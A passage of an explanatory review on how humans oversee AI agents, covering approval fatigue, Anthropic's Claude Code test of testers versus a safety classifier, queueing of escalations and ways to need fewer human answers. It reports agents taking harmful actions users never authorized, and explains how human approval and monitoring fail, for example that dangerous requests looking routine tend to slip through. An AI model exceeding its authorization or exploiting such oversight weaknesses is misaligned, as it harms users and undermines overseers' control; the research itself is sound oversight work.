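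People agree less about what is helpful or preferable than about what is risky. *AgentBoundary* (2026) collected 660 human annotations of agents at work. Where people rated the same material, their scores matched 91.5% of the time for riskiness but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the helpfulness figure only to 68.2%. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing answers agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of items, and in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people all agreed on about 25%. The tasks and the number of options vary too much for a strict ranking, but both *AgentBoundary* figures come from the same kind of material. An agent can probably rely more on answers about concrete risks than on those about overall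 quality.

Some of this disagreement isn't error. *AURA-Eval* dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and four more because several labels were defensible. People can also understand a question perfectly and want different things. A vote by 29 strangers on whether a robot may leave the front door open is weak evidence of what a cat owner wants. For an agent that serves one person, a majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters are trying to work out what that person wants, and know enough to do so.

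One way to separate error from differing values is to compare each person's choices with their own stated preferences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or deny every action of a simulated assistant. About 75% of the outcomes matched the preferences they had stated beforehand. Differences between people can't explain the other 25%, although some participants may have changed their minds once they saw an action in context.

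The participants also approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. This gap suggests that they weren't simply approving at random. Many participants probably wanted the phone call even though it wasn't part of the task, so counting every such approval as an error would overstate how often people are wrong.

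*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) surveyed 205 people about which personal data an assistant could share. Participants often granted too much access or too little, but their preferences tended to be consistent within a given context and similar to other people's. This suggests that much of the inconsistency in this kind of permission is error that an agent could learn to correct.

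### Questions that are easier to answer

An agent can also reduce errors by choosing questions that people find easy to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot chose its questions only to halve the range, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart.

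Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second divides the range at 5, as does comparing 2.5 with 7.5. Suppose the person's ideal speed is 3, each metre per second away from it lowers an option's value by 1, and *β* = 1 in the logistic choice model. They then choose correctly 55% of the time in the first comparison and 98% of the time in the second. By the formula for majority votes, reducing the chance of a wrong majority to 1% takes 928 answers for the first comparison and 10 for the second.

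Bıyık and colleagues traced the bad questions to a popular method called volume removal, which selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict. They proved that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer would reveal nothing. Their alternative is information gain, the measure Mindermann and colleagues used, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the robot's.

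In four simulated tasks, robots that used information gain learned faster and received fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Fifteen people in two simulations and twelve working with a real robot rated the information-gain questions as easier. In both simulations, people also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing one question at a time in this way was provably close to choosing the best sequence, but the 2021 paper says information gain has no such guarantee.

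Letting people answer "about equal" also reduced wrong answers in the simulations. With the setting Bıyık and colleagues used, a simulated person who finds two options equally good says so 46% of the time, instead of always picking one at random.

A demonstration at the start can save more questions than either change. In simulations reported in the 2021 paper, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. In a task with a robot arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations there. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had people rank items or pick out examples instead of labelling items one at a time, which cut learning time by more than 57% in a task about the sentiment of words.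 That figure doesn't show how many separate judgments people made.

These methods work because an agent that is learning preferences can choose from many questions. A robot that needs permission to move a particular box can't ask about an easier box instead. It can only describe the action and its consequences more clearly, as the fuller prompts did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

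## How answers change as the questions pile up

The calculations in the previous section assume that an overseer is as reliable on the hundredth question as on the first. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is known as approval fatigue. It has several causes, which would affect the answer to the hundredth question in different ways.

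If overseers simply get tired, their hundredth answer should be worse than their first, whatever the question is about. They should refuse more harmless requests as well as approve more dangerous ones, and a break should help.

Vigilance can also decline because dangerous requests are rare. People come to expect none, so they want stronger evidence before they refuse. They then approve more dangerous requests but refuse fewer harmless ones. The hundredth answer may be no worse than the thirtieth if the person had learned how rare danger is by the thirtieth. A run of dangerous requests would restore vigilance, but a break wouldn't help much.

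After approving 99 similar requests, a person can press "yes" out of habit without reading the next one. A request that looks unusual may still get their attention, so the greatest risk comes from a dangerous request that looks routine.

How hastily an overseer answers depends on what they are doing when the question arrives. The hundredth question will probably get as much attention as the first if it interrupts equally urgent work, but a hundred questions in an hour will probably get worse answers than a hundred spread over a month.

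Practice has the opposite effect, since someone who has seen 99 requests knows better what a normal one looks like.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this directly on its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) compares the two modes.

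Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to write code in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

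The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. Having a person check the commands it allowed would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

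Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like fatigue or habit. But even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failures can be explained without a long series of questions.

The decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If the fastest clickers were the most likely to get through 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of answering more prompts. Working on someone else's code may have made all the testers more careless than usual, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful.

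The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless ones. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some evidence that the classifier doesn't just block everything. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The article calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

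Anthropic was changing its product based on these results. From August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The company has a commercial interest in this change, since it reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on people paying more attention when more is at stake, which the experiment didn't test.

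Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between them or their tasks could account for some of the gap.

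If people really catch so few dangerous commands, it would take many more reviewers to make up for it, and they could block many harmless requests. A majority vote would catch even fewer dangerous commands, so suppose that a single refusal stops a command and that reviewers err independently. Matching the classifier's 89% would take 12 reviewers who each catch 17%, or about 43 who each catch 5%. If every reviewer also refused 3% of harmless requests, the group of 12 would stop 31% of harmless requests and the group of 43 would stop 73%.

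### Why people miss rare dangers

People may approve dangerous commands early on partly because they expect every command to be safe. Psychologists have studied this for decades with visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. In one artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Training doesn't remove the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists miss as many as 30% of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95%.

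Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to 30–40% or more only because targets became rarer. They attribute this mainly to a change in how much evidence people require before reporting a target. People's ability to tell targets from other items changes much less.

A standard model called signal detection theory shows how this could work for an agent's requests. Suppose each request gives the overseer a feeling of suspicion that can be measured as a number. For harmless requests, the numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For dangerous requests the mean is 2. The overseer refuses anything above a threshold. If a share *p* of requests is dangerous, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

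1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

| Dangerous requests (*p*) | Share of dangerous requests approved | Share of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The overseer in the last row isn't tired or inattentive, and makes far fewer mistakes in total than the one in the first row. But this threshold treats approving a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one as equally bad. If approving a dangerous request is 99 times worse, the best threshold at *p* = 1% goes back to 1. An overseer this cautious approves only 16% of dangerous requests, but also refuses 16% of harmless ones. The agent would lose fewer harmless requests if its requests made danger easier to recognize.

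The rarity of unsafe requests can't fully explain why people approve them. Hossain and colleagues tested volunteers on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and under an ordinary prompt the volunteers approved most of the unsafe ones. Lack of information was probably a bigger problem than fatigue or lack of suspicion.

The effect of rarity also depends on what people learn about their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues review studies in which people became less willing to report rare targets when they received feedback after each answer, but not without feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. An overseer who approves a harmless command usually sees the work continue, while the damage from a leaked password may not appear for months. Such one-sided feedback would probably encourage approval, but the search experiments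 didn't test it.

Researchers have had limited success in making people more alert to rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project that tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread test targets with feedback through a search task. People missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the kind the researchers had planted most often. By analogy, fake requests to delete files might help an overseer notice real deletions but not a data leak, and each fake request would add to the number of queries the overseer must answer.

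### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, compared with 93% in its earlier article. The company sees the higher figure as a sign that many people click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate alone can't show whether an overseer is paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful overseer who refuses those ten and 20 harmless but unwanted requests would have the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who approves all ten and refuses 30 harmless requests.

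Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and plans may need changes far more often than single commands do. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for single commands therefore reflects how often each kind of request should be refused as well as how carefully people read it.

People refuse more often when more of the requests go beyond the task. In Yan's experiment, the group that decided on all 18 actions allowed 94% of the 11 that the task required and 40% of the seven that went beyond it, or about 73% overall. Another group received only ten prompts because a model approved eight of the required actions automatically. This group allowed 46% of the actions beyond the task, so having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Participants finished the study in about 11 minutes on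 average, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue.

Overseers can also approve an action because they defer to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. An analyst who defers because the agent seems competent may do so even on the first question.

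Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped receiving questions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

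Users can still supervise an agent after turning off approval prompts. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This can be sensible when the user can correct mistakes afterwards, but it lacks the protection that asking first provides against permanent ones.

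### Medical alerts and code reviews

Hospitals and clinics have recorded people's responses to computer warnings over much longer periods. Their software warns clinicians about drug interactions and allergies and reminds them about recommended care. Clinicians override most of these messages. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that they override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts in some systems, and that the rate at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

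Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded with information at once, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years, with more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

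The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that pattern holds, three extra reminders would cut the acceptance rate to about a third, since 0.7³ = 0.34. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The numbers of patients and visits per year made no difference, which is evidence against general tiredness from work. The study compared clinicians without running an experiment, so other differences in their patients or practices could have contributed.

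Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians became used to an alert over time. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and responses probably declined because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months, perhaps because clinicians needed time to learn how to use the reminders, and then fell. But in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

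Clinicians can be right to override an alert, because they often know things about a patient that the software doesn't. An unnecessary alert still takes their attention, and repeating it rarely changes their answer. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. An agent that asks the same overseer again to check for an error may therefore get the same answer and make that person less responsive to its other questions.

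People reviewing code written by AI agents also approved a larger share of it, on average, as they did more reviews. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people over 207 days. The average approval rate was 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last. About half of all reviewers became more likely to approve, while 28% became less likely.

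The change was gradual, and the reviewers' comments stayed about as long and specific as before. If people had stopped reading the code, their comments would probably have become shorter or vaguer, though someone who approves without looking may leave no comment at all. Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the later code was better. More of it may have deserved approval, either because the agents improved or because people learned which tasks to give them.

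Fatigue can be hard to see in surveys because tired respondents can quit. People who finished the heart-transplant survey by Zilberstein and colleagues were still answering fairly consistently after an average of about 40 comparisons, but those most likely to tire had probably already quit. An overseer whose job is to answer an agent's questions can't quit as easily.

### What carries over to an agent's questions

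The findings about rare targets and repeated alerts probably apply best to requests for permission. An agent may make many similar requests, few of them dangerous, and answering "yes" lets the work continue. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over, because reading a command is very different from searching an image.

People comparing two options have less reason to approve out of habit, since neither answer is the usual one and there is no rare danger to find. Tiredness and practice should affect their answers more than habit does. A mentor who demonstrates an action can't just click "yes" either, but each query takes more work, so the mentor could tire after fewer of them. None of these studies compared how quickly people's answers get worse for the three kinds of question.

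Nor do they show how many questions are too many. For medical alerts, *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design* says there is little evidence about how many irrelevant ones clinicians can tolerate. To find the limit for an agent's questions, researchers would need to separate the effect of the questions already answered from the effect of the current one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) provides a way to do this for people who receive advice from an algorithm. It divides the total effect of the advice at time *t* into two parts:

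*τₜ* = *δₜ* + *Δₜ*,

where *δₜ* is the immediate effect and *Δₜ* is the effect of having become used to the advice. Even if people follow the advice just as often as before, *Δₜ* may not be zero, because they may follow it on different decisions.

A similar experiment on approval fatigue could give two randomly chosen groups the same request, as the first question for one group and the hundredth for the other. Some requests must be dangerous and others harmless, so that researchers could tell a loss of attention from a greater willingness to approve. Giving some people a break before the hundredth question would test for tiredness. Varying the share of dangerous requests would test for the effect of rarity, and varying the work that the questions interrupt, for haste. Anthropic's experiment had enough people for such a design, but with one dangerous command per session and no reported false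 alarms, researchers can't use its results to separate these causes.

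## How many questions one person can handle

Even an overseer who never got tired could answer only so many questions in an hour. The number of people a group of agents needs is

people = agents × actions per hour × escalation rate × hours per answer,

where the escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that it sends to a human for a decision. Suppose 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour and ask about 5% of them, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents ask 300 questions an hour, which take 9,000 seconds to answer, so they need 2.5 people answering without a break. One person can answer 120 such questions an hour. That is enough for 40 of these agents, or for all 100 if they ask about only 2% of their actions.

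The complexity of the environment affects the workload mainly by changing how often agents ask. After a million steps in ten dimensions, Plaut and colleagues' bound allows agents to ask on 53% of their steps. At that rate, the same 100 agents would need about 27 people. The time per answer matters just as much. Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt roughly doubled it, so prompts that help people judge better may also require twice as many people.

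### Two large groups of agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes a search of DNA data that Claude agents carried out with "only high-level direction from our scientists". *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number of agents at around 950. They worked for about 21 hours without human input. If each agent had asked one question an hour, people would have had to answer about 19,950 questions. At 30 seconds each, that would have taken about 166 person-hours, or eight people answering the whole time. This rate is hypothetical, but it isn't high, since an agent that takes 60 actions an hour would be asking about fewer than 2% of them.

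The calculation assumes that every agent ran for the full 21 hours, which is unlikely. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. That is about 227,000 tokens per session, which a model can process in much less time. If the average session lasted two hours, the answers would have taken only 16 person-hours.

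The agents gave people 19 reports to review. Even at an hour per report, that would take only 19 person-hours. People could wait until after the search to review the reports because searching a database damages nothing.

A driverless car often can't wait that long for a person. According to Waymo's *Advice not control*, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the whole fleet were driving, each car could use at most 84 seconds of human time per hour, enough for two or three 30-second answers. How often the cars request help isn't public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that replied to a US senator disclosed how often remote assistants step in.

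### Why queues grow before capacity is reached

An overseer who has just enough time to answer every question will still fall behind, because questions don't arrive evenly. The overseer can't save idle time for later. When several questions arrive together, a busy overseer has little spare time in which to catch up.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, uses a standard formula for the average wait before someone takes up a question:

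wait = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*).

Here *λ* is the number of questions that arrive per hour, *μ* is the number one person can answer per hour, *c* is the number of people, and *P* is the probability that everyone is busy when a question arrives. The formula assumes that questions arrive independently of each other and that some take much longer to answer than others. With one person and an average of 30 seconds per answer, it gives these waits:

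| Share of time spent answering | Questions per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 96 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | 119 | 50 minutes |

If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply.

Agents wait less when their overseers share a queue. The 100 agents that need 2.5 people would wait an average of 42 seconds with three people on duty and 6 seconds with four. If each of the three people served only their own third of the agents, the average wait would be two and a half minutes, because one person could be idle while another had a backlog.

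Small increases in the agents' caution can then make waits much longer. With three people on duty, raising the escalation rate from 5% to 5.9% increases the average wait from 42 seconds to nearly ten minutes. At 6%, the queue grows without limit. Besanson concludes that designers can't decide when an agent should ask without also deciding how many people will be available to answer.

Questions that arrive in bursts make the waits longer than the formula predicts. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a surge of requests caused a backlog and that late answers added to the congestion. Many cars needed confirmation at the same time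 because they all met the same unusual conditions. Other agents that share a design and an environment will probably do the same, so a team large enough for an average day may be too small when its answers are needed most.

### Agents that share one person

An agent can answer some of its questions by searching old records instead of asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one overseer. Each agent is missing one requirement for its task, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase, and has some work that doesn't depend on that requirement. In each period, an agent can search the records or do some of that work. It can also submit a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search finds the answer. The overseer is available in each period with a fixed probability and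 answers at most one question at a time. The aim is to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

*pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

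For *p* = 60% and *α* = 50%, the chance falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can be better off asking sooner even when it has other useful work to do. In one of their examples, a period of delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The overseer is available half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a single search settles whether they do.

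- An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails. It needs a human answer 50% of the time.
- An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately. If the overseer is available, the agent works while it gets the answer, and otherwise it searches. It needs a human answer 75% of the time.

The busy agent loses nothing by waiting for an answer, because it has other work to do while it waits, but a search would delay that work. An agent that asks more often isn't necessarily making worse use of the overseer's attention.

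Wang and colleagues prove that if each waiting question is scored using only its own task, no scoring rule makes it always optimal for the overseer to answer the highest-scoring question next. Their proof uses three tasks with no other work left and an overseer who is always available.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
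| C | 0.5 | 0% |

While the overseer answers one question, the other agents can search. Suppose only A and B are waiting. If the overseer answers A first, B will still need an answer with probability 90%, so the expected loss from further delay is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the overseer answers B first, A will still need an answer with probability 25%, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The overseer should therefore start with A.

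Adding C, which only the overseer can resolve, means the overseer should start with B instead of A, although nothing about A or B has changed. If the overseer starts with A, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will need answers. The expected cost of further delay is then 1.85. If the overseer starts with B, A's search will probably succeed and leave the overseer free for C, which reduces the expected cost to about 1.63. The small costs of searching and asking don't affect the choice with or without C. Scores calculated separately for A and B would put them in the same order with or without C, so that order would be wrong in one of the two cases.

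A similar problem arose during the San Francisco power cut. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

The simple rule of answering the most urgent question first is optimal when only the overseer can supply the missing answers and the agents have no other work. Requests for permission may often fit this case, since old records can't show whether the overseer will allow something new.

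For other cases, Wang and colleagues calculate the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The difference between a pair's cost with one shared overseer and its cost with two separate overseers is the price of sharing. Their method adds up these prices to estimate how much each decision will delay the other tasks. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and the largest gap was 1.87%. Its cost was lower than that of three common rules:

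- 18% lower than asking about everything in order of urgency
- 29% lower than searching once and then asking
- 31% lower than asking about everything in random order

Most of this saving came from each agent choosing well between searching and asking. A version that did not account for sharing was within 1.24% of the optimum on average, although its worst gap was 21%. Accounting for sharing mattered more in larger groups, and it reduced costs by 12% with 48 tasks.

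Wang and colleagues also gave AI agents purchasing tasks in which they had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery limit. The method had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other methods in one. Its advantage over ignoring the price of sharing was largest when searches were expensive and the overseer was available only a quarter of the time. In that setting, the agents asked three questions per group of four tasks instead of four, and costs fell by an average of 11%, though the savings varied widely among the ten groups.

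The overseer in this study was a script that always gave the right answer. The mathematical model also assumes that all answers and successful searches are correct, and that agents never act on a guess. The results therefore show how to reduce delay, but not how to prevent harm. A hurried overseer who approved everything would be treated as fast and accurate in the model.

### When more reviews catch less

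Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose answers get worse. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, and from the 65th review onwards the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

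Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or too dangerous to allow. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and an AI model for the rest. It escalates every action that scores at or above a threshold to the reviewer and allows the others. If the threshold is too high, the guard allows dangerous actions, but if it is too low, the reviewer gets tired from too many requests and approves them.

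| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions. The policy exceeds the reviewer's capacity because the guard often misses dangerous actions in this deliberately difficult set, and even a tired reviewer catches some of them. A more accurate guard could escalate fewer actions.

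Extra reviews do harm in this simulation only when they come before a dangerous action. If the reviewer could look at the riskiest actions first, the extra reviews would come last and could only help, since catching one dangerous action in five is better than catching none. But an agent usually can't hold back a day's actions so that someone can sort them.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people. Turan also assumed that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. All the labels come from one author, and when Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority view matched those labels only 74% of the time. The simulation therefore shows that escalating everything can be worse than escalating less, but it doesn't show what escalation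 rate is best for real people.

It also doesn't include breaks, so it can't show how long a shift should be. In the example with 100 agents, each person answers 120 questions an hour and would exceed a capacity of 25 questions in under 13 minutes.

### How to tell when asking has stopped being feasible

Asking can fail in four ways, and each needs its own test.

To check whether there are too many questions for the reviewers, an operator can divide the number of people the workload equation calls for by the number on duty. If the result is 1 or more, the backlog will keep growing. In a running system, the age of the oldest unanswered question also shows whether the backlog is growing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, depending on the level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the operator should slow the agents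 down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Answers may also come too late for the task. Besanson's test checks whether the average wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. For an agent that asks first, the equivalent limit is how long the task can safely pause. In Besanson's example, an agent holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes, then treats it as refused if no manager has answered. With three people on duty and an escalation rate of 5.9%, the average wait is just under ten minutes and passes the test, but about 36% of requests would wait longer than ten minutes if none left the queue. Measuring the share of requests that miss the deadline is therefore safer. Refusing by default works only if doing nothing is safe. Waymo's waiting cars, for example, made the traffic worse.

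Overseers may answer promptly without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests mixing in requests already known to be dangerous. If overseers refuse these exactly as often as harmless requests, their answers carry no information about danger. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and an overseer refuses 5% of those and 3% of the harmless ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a request is dangerous only from 1% to 0.98%. If the overseer refused 90% of the dangerous ones, an approval would lower it to 0.1%. A hundred planted requests are enough to measure the refusal rate for dangerous requests to within about ten percentage points, and answering them takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

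Careless answers can also make the workload look manageable. If people spend 5 seconds on each request instead of 30, the 100 agents seem to need less than half a person instead of 2.5. The workload equation should therefore use the time per answer of people who catch most of the planted requests.

Finally, the overseer may be unable to judge the question, however carefully they read it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that supervising an agent means keeping an accurate mental picture of a large and varied stream of information. One test for this problem is to give the planted requests to rested people, one at a time and with no deadline. If they catch most of the dangerous ones, a lighter workload should help. If they miss as many as the busy overseers do, neither a lighter workload nor more reviewers with the same knowledge will solve the problem. Someone must work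 out the right answers before the test, so nobody can run it for actions whose consequences no one understands.

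## Ways to need fewer human answers, and what each gives up

When agents ask more questions than their overseers can answer, the operator can add overseers or reduce the number of questions people must answer. One answer can cover many actions, the agent can act without asking wherever a mistake is reversible, software can answer in the overseer's place, or the agent can start with answers people have already given. Each of these four methods lets through some mistakes that an attentive person, asked about every action, would have caught.

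### One answer for many actions

A robot that has to move 20 boxes can ask about each one, or it can ask once, "May I move any box in this room?" The broader request counts as one query only if the overseer makes a single decision about boxes in general. Not considering each box saves 19 queries, but the overseer may then approve moving a box they would have refused. If each box independently has a 1% chance of holding something the overseer wouldn't want moved, the chance that a general yes covers at least one such box is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

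An overseer who knows of an exception can refuse the general request, and the robot can then ask about each box. That takes 1 + 20 × 0.18 = 4.6 questions on average. The saving shrinks quickly as exceptions become more common. At 5% per box the average is 13.8 questions, and at 20% it is 20.8, slightly more than the 20 needed to ask about each box from the start.

People often grant much broader permissions than they need. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. By its figures, at least 48% of those users had allowed either every command or a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but ignores these broad ones because they would let the commands that could do the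 most damage bypass its reviewer.

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan. For a 20-step plan, it then asks one question, plus one each time it has to depart from the plan. If each step has a 2% chance of forcing a departure, the agent asks an average of 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4 questions.

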